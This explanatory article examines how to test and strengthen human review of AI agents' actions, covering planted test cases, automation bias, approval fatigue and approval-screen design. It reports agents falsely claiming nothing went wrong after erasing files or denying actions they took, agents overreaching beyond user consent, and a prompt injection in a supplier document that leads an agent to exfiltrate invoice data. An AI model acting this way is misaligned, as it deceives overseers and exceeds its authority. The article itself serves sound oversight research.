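The lender's rubric already lets reviewers mark a case as a close call. If the instructions require this mark whenever a careful colleague could reasonably give the other verdict, it can mostly replace a response set.

### When the reference score is wrong

Even a small rate of human error can make a good rater look bad when violations are rare. Return to the month in which 200 of the agent's 10,000 explanations broke the rule, and suppose that reviewers score every case. They catch 90% of the violations, which is 180, and wrongly fail 1% of the 9,800 compliant explanations, which is 98. They therefore record 278 violations. Now suppose that the lender compares a perfect rater, one that flags all 200 violations and nothing else, with these scores:

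| | Perfect rater flags | Perfect rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record a violation | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| Reviewers record compliance | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Although the rater has made no mistakes, it appears to catch only 180 of 278 violations, or 65%, and its kappa is 0.75. Both scores are too low mostly because reviewers failed 98 compliant explanations.

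Because of the same errors, the perfect rater would fail the lender's acceptance test 19 times out of 20. The test allows no violations among 300 passed cases, and reviewers wrongly fail 1% of the cases that the perfect rater passes.

Using two reviewers and an adjudicator, as in the lender's blind sample, removes most of this problem if their mistakes are independent. With the same individual error rates, the team would catch about 97% of violations and wrongly fail 0.03% of compliant cases. The perfect rater would appear to catch about 98.5% of violations and would pass the 300-case test about 91% of the time. But the extra readings don't help if all three reviewers misread the rubric in the same way.

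An imperfect reference can also make a rater look better than it is. The lender's real rater catches 80% of violations and flags 3% of compliant cases. If its errors are unrelated to those of single reviewers, it appears to catch 53% of violations. If it still catches 80% but makes the reviewers' mistakes too, it misses the 20 violations they missed and flags the 98 compliant cases they wrongly failed. It then matches them on 258 of the 278 recorded violations and appears to catch 93%. A high score against human reviewers may therefore mean only that the rater makes the same mistakes they do.

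If the lender knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct its estimate of how often the agent breaks the rule. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-fail rate) / (catch rate − false-fail rate).

In this example, the correction gives (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%, which is the true rate. But small errors in the inputs can change the result substantially. If the lender believed its reviewers' false-fail rate was 0.5% instead of 1%, it would get about 2.5%.

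### Human oversight as a control to be validated

The drug industry already has to show that the systems behind a clinical trial work as intended. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, extends this requirement to human review of an agent's work, treating it as a control that a firm must test along with the rest of the workflow.

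To rate an agent's risk under the framework, a firm first scores the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. It then multiplies that score by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how much they could affect patients. An agent that plans and carries out analyses of disease patterns gets 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10, which counts as high risk. The firm calculates this initial rating before it considers any controls, so it can't lower the rating by promising that a person will check the output. Human review can reduce the risk that remains after controls are considered.

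Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. They also want firms to test whether a failure is still visible when the reviewer gets involved. For example, an agent that ranks hospitals for a trial might silently drop those with missing data. A reviewer who sees only the finished ranking could reject an implausible result, but could not tell if a plausible one left out a good hospital.

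The evidence for VITAL supports its design more than its effectiveness. The team behind VITAL reviewed 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts. They then applied the framework to four uses, two based on real systems at the drug company AstraZeneca and two invented as illustrations, but they don't report how many errors any human reviewer caught. The risk multipliers are also illustrative. When the team tried a narrower range of values, three of the four uses dropped to a lower risk category.

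The paper states that these applications do not yet show how well the framework performs. Its authors plan a 12-to-18-month evaluation of three to five systems in at least two organisations. AstraZeneca funded the work, in collaboration with the research-services company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA, and many of the authors work for those companies. The principle that a firm should test its reviewers doesn't depend on the scoring formula, but the lender needs a method for testing them.

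### Planted cases

Airport security has a suitable model called *threat image projection*. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real and learns afterwards that it was a test. The operator knows which bags contain a projected threat, so it can calculate what share of these threats screeners catch.

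The lender can plant cases of known status among its reviewers' ordinary work:

1. Take real explanations from earlier months and edit some to create a breach, for example by changing "interest continues" to "interest stops". Leave others compliant.
2. Have two senior compliance staff score each planted case separately. Keep only those on which they agree without hesitation.
3. Ask somebody outside the review team to put the cases into the queue at random, in the usual format. The software must prevent a planted case from changing an account or reaching a customer.
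4. Record each reviewer's score, and only then reveal that the case was planted.
5. Remove the planted cases before calculating the agent's violation rate or the rater's errors.

Reviewers should know that the lender uses planted cases, but not which cases are planted. Keeping the practice secret would damage trust once someone recognised a planted case.

Suppose that reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted violations. The catch rate is 70%, but 40 cases leave a wide margin. A common choice for a proportion from a small sample is the Wilson interval, which Ghimire and Damian also use. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

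(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If reviewers catch 70% of 40 planted violations (*p* = 0.7, *n* = 40), the interval for their catch rate is about 55% to 82%. If they recorded 140 violations in a month and never failed a compliant case, the actual total could plausibly be between about 170 and 255. Estimating the catch rate to within about 5 points would take about 320 planted violations.

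The result applies to the team as a whole. Ranking individual reviewers on it would mostly reward luck, because each sees too few cases. If eight reviewers each received five of the 40 cases, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% would have a 17% chance of catching all five and a 16% chance of catching two or fewer.

Planted cases are most useful for measuring missed violations and are less efficient for measuring false fails. If reviewers correctly passed all 40 planted compliant cases, their actual false-fail rate could still be as high as 7%, and the earlier example showed how much trouble 1% can cause. It is easier to have a second person rescore every failed case, mixed with some passed ones, without seeing the original scores, because few cases fail.

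### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

A catch rate from planted cases applies to real ones only if both are equally hard for reviewers to spot. Planted cases are probably easier, because someone editing a case to create a breach tends to write an obvious one, such as a false statement about interest. A real breach may be an omission or a reassuring tone that misleads a borrower. The lender's second planting step makes the planted cases easier still by discarding any on which the senior staff hesitate. The lender should therefore treat the 70% catch rate as optimistic for subtle breaches.

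Edits can also make a conversation inconsistent. If somebody changes the agent's message to say that interest stops, but the borrower's next message still thanks the agent for explaining that interest continues, an alert reviewer will suspect a test. Real violations from earlier months avoid this problem, but the lender knows only about the ones somebody caught, so they exclude the kinds that everyone misses. Violations that a reviewer passed and customers later complained about are especially valuable, even if there are only a few.

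To test whether planted cases resemble ordinary ones, the lender can mix the two, give them to people who have not seen them before, and ask which are planted. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the planted cases need more work. The lender should also report results by type of breach, since an average would hide the difference between, for example, a 95% catch rate for false statements and a 40% rate for omissions.

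Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how common violations are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in a 2005 paper in *Nature* that people searching simulated baggage images missed far more targets when targets were rare. If the lender plants 40 violations among 300 cases, reviewers may look harder than they do in ordinary work, where 2% of explanations break the rule. Planting one violation in every 100 cases would change that rate less, but reviewers would have to score about 4,000 cases to see 40 planted violations.

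The lender can't plant a case to test reviewers if a careful person could reasonably pass or fail the explanation, because the case has no known correct answer. For those cases, the lender can measure how its reviewers split and whether each one is consistent over time, and it can ask borrowers what they understood.

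## How reviewers fail when they approve agent actions

Approving an agent's action differs from scoring a sample of finished cases. The agent has already chosen what to do and has usually explained why, a customer is waiting, and the reviewer may have dozens of similar requests to answer. Reviewers in this position may defer to the agent, tire of its requests, stop expecting violations, lack the facts they need, or have no real power to refuse. These failures can occur together, but they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

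### Automation bias

Automation bias comes from deference rather than tiredness, so it can affect the first case of the day as much as the hundredth. In a 2023 experiment, "Automation Bias in Mammography", Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each image was shown with a rating supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers made wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. When the AI rating was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%.

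Along with a rating, an agent that asks for approval gives reasons and a record of its steps, which can make a wrong action look sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser under a person's supervision.

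In the first study, participants supervised the agent on everyday tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza-ordering task, the agent logged three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

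For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, measured in standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a firm that judged the interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have considered it a success.

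The remedy for this kind of deference is to give reviewers evidence that the agent did not write. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused files or had weaknesses that would allow misuse. Among reports of harm or a working attack that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims about events in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People rarely publish reports of uneventful sessions, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use. They do show that an agent's summary is poor evidence of its conduct, as Huyut also found when simulated bank agents denied actions they had just executed.

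Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a direct test of withholding the agent's account from a reviewer, although the reviewer is a machine. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model called the classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results returned by tools, the classifier did worse at catching actions that go beyond what the user would approve. People may respond differently, but the experiments on radiologists and browser agents give little reason to think they would be unaffected.

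For the invented lender, independent evidence means the customer's messages, the account data and the server's record of each tool call. When reviewers see the agent's recommendation also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on supervising agents, advises reviewers to record their own view before seeing the recommendation, much as in blind scoring.

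### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue depends on how many requests a person has answered and how alike they are, so even a reviewer who distrusts the agent can suffer from it. Anthropic's article about its own product, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a single command or make a single change, but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work.

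A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless. The contrast with plans suggests that users object when a decision is large enough to be worth their attention, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

Stronger evidence comes from what users do to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched permission requests off for a session or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions that can run almost any program). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, and in 80 of those 105 the user had let the agent act without asking. If a firm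 asks its staff for too many approvals, they may therefore stop reviewing actions altogether, even though its policy still requires them to.

Reviewer fatigue can also make a firm's data about its agent misleading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce what tired people accept, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and do not report an observed case. A lender that reports "staff approved 99% of plans" as proof of quality also mistakes approval for success, even if it doesn't train the agent on those approvals.

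### Anthropic's test of people and the classifier

In August 2026, before making auto mode the default for several groups of customers, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval and its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

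The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The article also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, from which the full table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

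The column for allowed commands is especially relevant to a firm that wants a person as a second line of defence. The testers caught six, or 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the number blocked from 937 to only 943.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the article does not say whether the software chose at random when each dangerous command appeared. Part of the decline could therefore reflect differences between testers with short sessions and those with long ones.

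Several things limit what a lender can conclude from the test. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the article announces and promotes the feature that the results support. The testers were working in an artificial environment where a deleted file would not have harmed them, so people protecting their own systems might look harder. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to judge than a case under a judgement rule. Almost anyone who reads a command that wipes a database can see the danger, but competent reviewers may disagree about whether an explanation was adequate. The test is therefore good evidence that people can stop reading what they approve, but it does not show that a model judges adequacy or pressure better than a person does.

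In Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier code changes but has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether a vague request covers a drastic action requires judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an independent test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

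Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

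Despite these results, the company recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier article says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The software also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person then sees requests from a session where something unusual is happening, which is a better use of attention than approving every routine command.

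### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to have people set rules in advance, so that software can allow or refuse most actions without asking them. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions involving email, travel, money and personal data. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

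Participants worked under one of three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

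| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Overreaching requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The group that set its own rules received fewer requests than the group that decided every action, but approved more of the overreach it saw. Including actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, it stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for the other group. This was mostly because of the rules its members chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, and only 16 were "never". The assigned work required no private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked every overreaching request without hindering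 the work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

People were also inconsistent within a single session. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle sample actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later sent someone an overreaching action that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other two approval rates, because people who had chosen "never" were not shown those actions. The last participants recruited were also all assigned to the group that set rules, although the result was similar in the original randomised sample. No real money or data was at stake. Some of the overreach may also have seemed helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is not obviously a mistake for someone who welcomes such a call.

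Even with those reservations, the study shows that reducing the number of requests is not enough. A rule saves reviewers' attention and protects the customer only if it settles the decision. The lender's compliance staff could decide before launch that the agent may never contact a borrower's employer, and code could then enforce that ban. If they wrote "ask first" instead, a reviewer would have to decide the same question later, perhaps on a busy afternoon.

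Another way to reduce requests is to combine several small ones into a single decision. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent works without asking permission for each command, and at the end the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did with the usual permission requests (99%), and users were interrupted less. In another 11 tasks, commands had hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still held for the user to review.

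Waiting until the end to review changes works only when software can hold them back or undo them. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS still asks before it allows access to sensitive files. The evaluation shows that the user would have had the chance to reject the three harmful sets of changes, but it does not measure how often people would have done so.

The lender can apply the same idea to a hardship case. The software can hold the plan, the message and the payment date and present them as one proposal, instead of asking about each separately. Each proposal should cover only one borrower's case. A single "approve all" button for 50 borrowers' plans would also reduce the number of decisions, but nobody could judge 50 conversations at once.

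### When violations are rare

Even rested and sceptical people miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the simulated baggage searches. "If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It" (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

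One explanation is that people who rarely find a target learn to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report one. These habits are usually sensible because most of their alarms would be false, but they become dangerous when a single miss does great harm.

In some experiments on approval, half of all requests are unsafe, and in Yan's simulated day, seven of 18 actions were overreach. Violations are rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there would probably catch a smaller share of them than those participants did. Anthropic's test, with a single dangerous command in each session, is closer to ordinary conditions in this respect.

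The lender can make violations more common in its reviewers' queue by letting validated checks clear routine cases. In the hypothetical month, a reviewer who read only flagged cases would find a violation in about one of every three, instead of one in 50, and so would have good reason to keep looking. Planted cases also raise the rate slightly.

Time is the other remedy, since people who expect to find nothing tend to stop early. The evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people were each given six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could inspect it, test it and question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed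 the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A reviewer with only two minutes probably cannot do the work that successful checking involved. However, the difference in times does not prove that participants would have caught the other defects if they had spent longer, because those who caught a defect also had to spend time fixing it.

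How people used the time also mattered. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 that checking was generic, such as running the given example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. The given example might not show that error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

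This is a reason for the lender to ask reviewers a specific question, such as "Does the message say what happens if the borrower misses a payment?", rather than tell them to review carefully. The question directs them to a particular passage. Making reviewers wait before they can click "approve" would not do this, because they could look at something else while they wait.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a case needs more time. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

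Seeing a failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, an annual training day on spotting bad plans will not keep reviewers alert for long. Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they saw which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of that gain, but regular feedback on missed violations is easy enough to try.

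### Missing context

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time will approve a harmful action if the screen does not show what makes it harmful. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative requests were a cause in 31 of their 290 reports. For example, a request to run a program called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

An action can look acceptable by itself and be wrong only because of what happened before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved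 and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen with 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer decided 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
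| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's instructions, listed exactly what the agent was about to do, and combined the relevant history into one statement. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from the full invoice data and that approval would send it to the auditor. It included links to the log entries supporting each claim. It did not label the action a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the consequence with the instructions.

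Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Reorganising those facts to show the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval for the adjusted difference runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The reorganisation may therefore have had no effect on approvals, although it did save a few seconds per decision. It showed no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the two fuller screens. Because half the requests were unsafe and the volunteers were unpaid members of the public, the percentages will not apply to a lender's staff, but the ranking of the first three screens is more likely to hold.

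A statement of consequences must also be accurate. Hossain and colleagues generate theirs from a monitor that records the agent's operations and does not use its explanations. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but 64% when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statement may approve the violations the monitor misses without opening the log, which would be a new form of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should deliberately show people wrong summaries and count how many they catch.

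For the grieving borrower whose case the lender's rater escalated, a conventional screen would read "Create 18-month plan at $310 a month and send message: approve or refuse?" A better one would put these facts above the buttons:

- *Rule:* The agent must not press a customer who shows signs of vulnerability.
- *Action:* Create the plan and send the message below. The message states that the offer ends on Friday.
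- *Customer's words:* She has had difficulties "since the funeral" and will take whatever the lender offers.
- *Consequence:* If she does not accept by Friday, the offer lapses and the lender collects the full instalment.
- *Not known:* Whether her income has changed.

Software can fill in the rule, the action and the consequence from the lender's own records. Choosing which of the customer's words matter is harder because it takes the same judgement as applying the rule. If a model chooses the quotation, it may leave out the sentence that would have changed the reviewer's mind. The screen should therefore open with the whole conversation when it is short. When it is longer, the reviewer should read at least the customer's messages before seeing the model's selection. Stating what evidence is missing, as the last line does, also helps, because a reviewer can mistake a blank space for a sign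 that nothing is wrong.

### Responsibility without authority

Some reviewers see a problem but cannot act on it. Their name goes on the decision, but a refusal needs a manager's signature, delays the customer or counts against their daily target. Green warned of this in his critique of human oversight.

A reviewer can also lack authority informally, because they know too little to challenge the agent. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant understood what the code should produce but not fully how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. The groups had only six and seven people. Even so, a firm that gives hardship reviews to new staff because the agent "does the difficult part" should expect them to refuse too rarely.

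The remedy is to give reviewers real power to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers with expertise in the work, excluding anyone who benefits from an approval, and removing targets that reward volume. These proposals are sensible and draw on earlier research on automation, but the paper does not test them. None of the experiments described here varied the reviewer's authority either, so this remedy has the weakest direct evidence. It is still worth adopting, because better screens and more time can inform reviewers but cannot change what happens to the customer if reviewers cannot refuse.

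Reviewers do sometimes stop harmful actions. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, a human maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code.

At the lender, a reviewer's power to refuse a plan depends on the workflow. Refusing should take no more clicks than approving, and reviewers should be able to edit a plan as well as reject it. A refusal should pause the next collection, just as an unanswered request does, or reviewers will approve doubtful plans to spare people a failed payment. Time spent on a refused case should count as finished work.

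The lender can check whether reviewers have real power to refuse plans by tracking what happens to the plans they refuse. Suppose reviewers refuse 60 plans in a month and managers reinstate 55 of them unchanged. Either the reviewers are applying the rule wrongly or the managers are overruling it, and scoring those 60 cases blind would help show which. A month with no refusals also needs checking, because it could mean that the agent made no mistakes, that nobody was reading the plans, or that staff had learned not to object.

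## What human review costs

Reviewers who have time to read a case and permission to refuse it cost more than reviewers who only click "approve". Their pay is the most visible cost, but customers also wait for decisions, some lose plans they should have had, and reviewers may read upsetting material all day. The lender can measure each cost separately:

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer time | Minutes from opening a case to recording a decision, including written reasons |
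| Specialist pay | Hourly pay plus benefits and overheads, for each role |
| Delay | Hours from the agent's proposal to the final decision, and payments missed in between |
| False refusals | Blind rescoring of a sample of refused cases |
| Training and adjudication | Hours that trainers, trainees and adjudicators spend away from ordinary cases |
| Harm to reviewers | Confidential wellbeing surveys, sick leave and resignations |

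False refusals are easy to overlook because borrowers don't complain about a plan they never heard of. Reviewers who wrongly refuse 1% of the agent's 9,800 compliant cases would hold up 98 borrowers a month. Giving reviewers better information may not solve this. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screens that reduced unsafe approvals also came with slightly more refusals of legitimate requests.

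### Published figures for time and pay

Medical researchers often pay people to read patients' records and extract facts from them. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, reviewers took an average of 2.5 minutes to check whether a hospital admission note showed that the patient lived in a care facility. At $15 to $20 an hour for research assistants, each note cost $0.63 to $0.83 to review, excluding employer taxes, onboarding and training.

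Longer records and harder questions take far more time. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, a trained clinician needed 15 to 20 minutes per record to identify a disease of the oesophagus. *A Semiautomated Chart Review for Assessing the Development of Radiation Pneumonitis* reports 30 minutes per chart, with charts averaging 28 documents. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 cases, or about 46 minutes per case. The ten minutes used for the lender below is an assumption within this wide range, and a real lender should time its own reviewers.

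Financial compliance has better figures on pay. US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) estimates that staff take 20 minutes to decide whether a case merits a report and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file one. Its totals imply a labour cost of $49 an hour for deciding and $29 for documenting. The rate for deciding is presumably higher because more senior people do it. Benefits account for about a third of both rates. FinCEN (2025) has since issued new guidance on decisions not to file, so the 25-minute estimate may be out of date.

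The cost of a whole report is disputed. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) estimates that one takes 1.98 hours, or about $75 at the notice's average labour cost of $37.79 an hour. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), an advocacy group for banks, surveyed 15 large banks and estimated 21.41 hours, or about $809 at the same rate.

Much of this gap probably comes from what each side counted. FinCEN left out the work of reviewing alerts from monitoring software and turning some into cases. The institute counted all the hours staff spent on alerts, investigations and quality checks, including those that led nowhere, and divided them by the number of reports filed. FinCEN kept its figure and replied that the survey was unlikely to apply to all banks, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Comments Regarding Reports by Financial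 Institutions of Suspicious Transactions* (2024), a joint letter with four other industry groups. The objection is reasonable, since every surveyed bank had at least $100 billion in assets. But a firm that budgets only for cases that end in a finding will hire too few people.

Training and adjudication can also take many hours. Suppose the lender's eight reviewers each spend two days learning the rubric, for a total of 128 hours. Two people then score a blind sample of 300 cases, which takes 100 hours. If they disagree on 30 cases and a third person spends 15 minutes on each, adjudication adds 7.5 hours. Training would take more time than scoring, at least in the first month.

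### The cost of finding one violation

Reading all 10,000 explanations at ten minutes each would take about 1,667 hours a month, the work of 13 people if each spends 130 hours a month on cases. At the $10 a review assumed earlier, which is $60 an hour, this would cost about $100,000 a month.

Reviewers must read far more cases to find a violation among those the rater passed than among those it flagged. In the hypothetical month, 160 of the 454 flagged cases were violations, compared with 40 of the 9,546 passed cases.

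| Cases that reviewers read | Cases read per violation present | Time per violation found by perfect reviewers | Time if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rater | 2.8 | 28 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Random sample of all cases | 50 | 8.3 hours | 11.9 hours |
| Passed by the rater | 239 | 40 hours | 57 hours |

A reviewer who catches only 70% of violations spends the same time reading but finds fewer of them, so every figure in the last column is the perfect-reviewer figure divided by 0.7. The lender would still pay $100,000 to read everything but would find 140 violations instead of 200.

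A second reader would raise the share of violations caught from 70% to 91%, if each reader independently catches 70% and the lender counts a violation that either of them finds. Catching the extra 42 violations would take another 1,667 hours, or about 40 hours per additional violation.

With perfect reviewers, the lender would spend about $2,400 to find each violation among the passed cases. If a bad explanation costs a borrower $2,000, that is more than the borrower loses. It therefore seems sensible to read only the flagged cases, which takes 76 hours a month.

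The lender still has to read some of the cases the rater passed, because only those show what the rater misses. Reading a random sample of 300 costs $3,000. The sample is useful mainly because it shows whether the lender can keep relying on the rater for the other 9,000 or so.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Reviewers also need spare time, because cases do not arrive evenly. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes escalated cases in order. Cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and review times vary randomly around ten minutes, so the reviewer can handle six cases an hour. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

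time in hours = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour).

If a reviewer can handle six cases an hour and five arrive, the average case takes 1 / (6 − 5) = 1 hour, made up of 50 minutes of waiting and 10 minutes of review. With 5.7 arrivals an hour, the average is 1 / (6 − 5.7), or three hours and 20 minutes. A 14% increase in caseload more than triples the average time because the share of the day the reviewer has free to clear a backlog falls from 17% to 5%. At six or more arrivals an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

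These are long-run averages. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty takes weeks of working time to approach them, so a manager may conclude in the first week that staffing is adequate.

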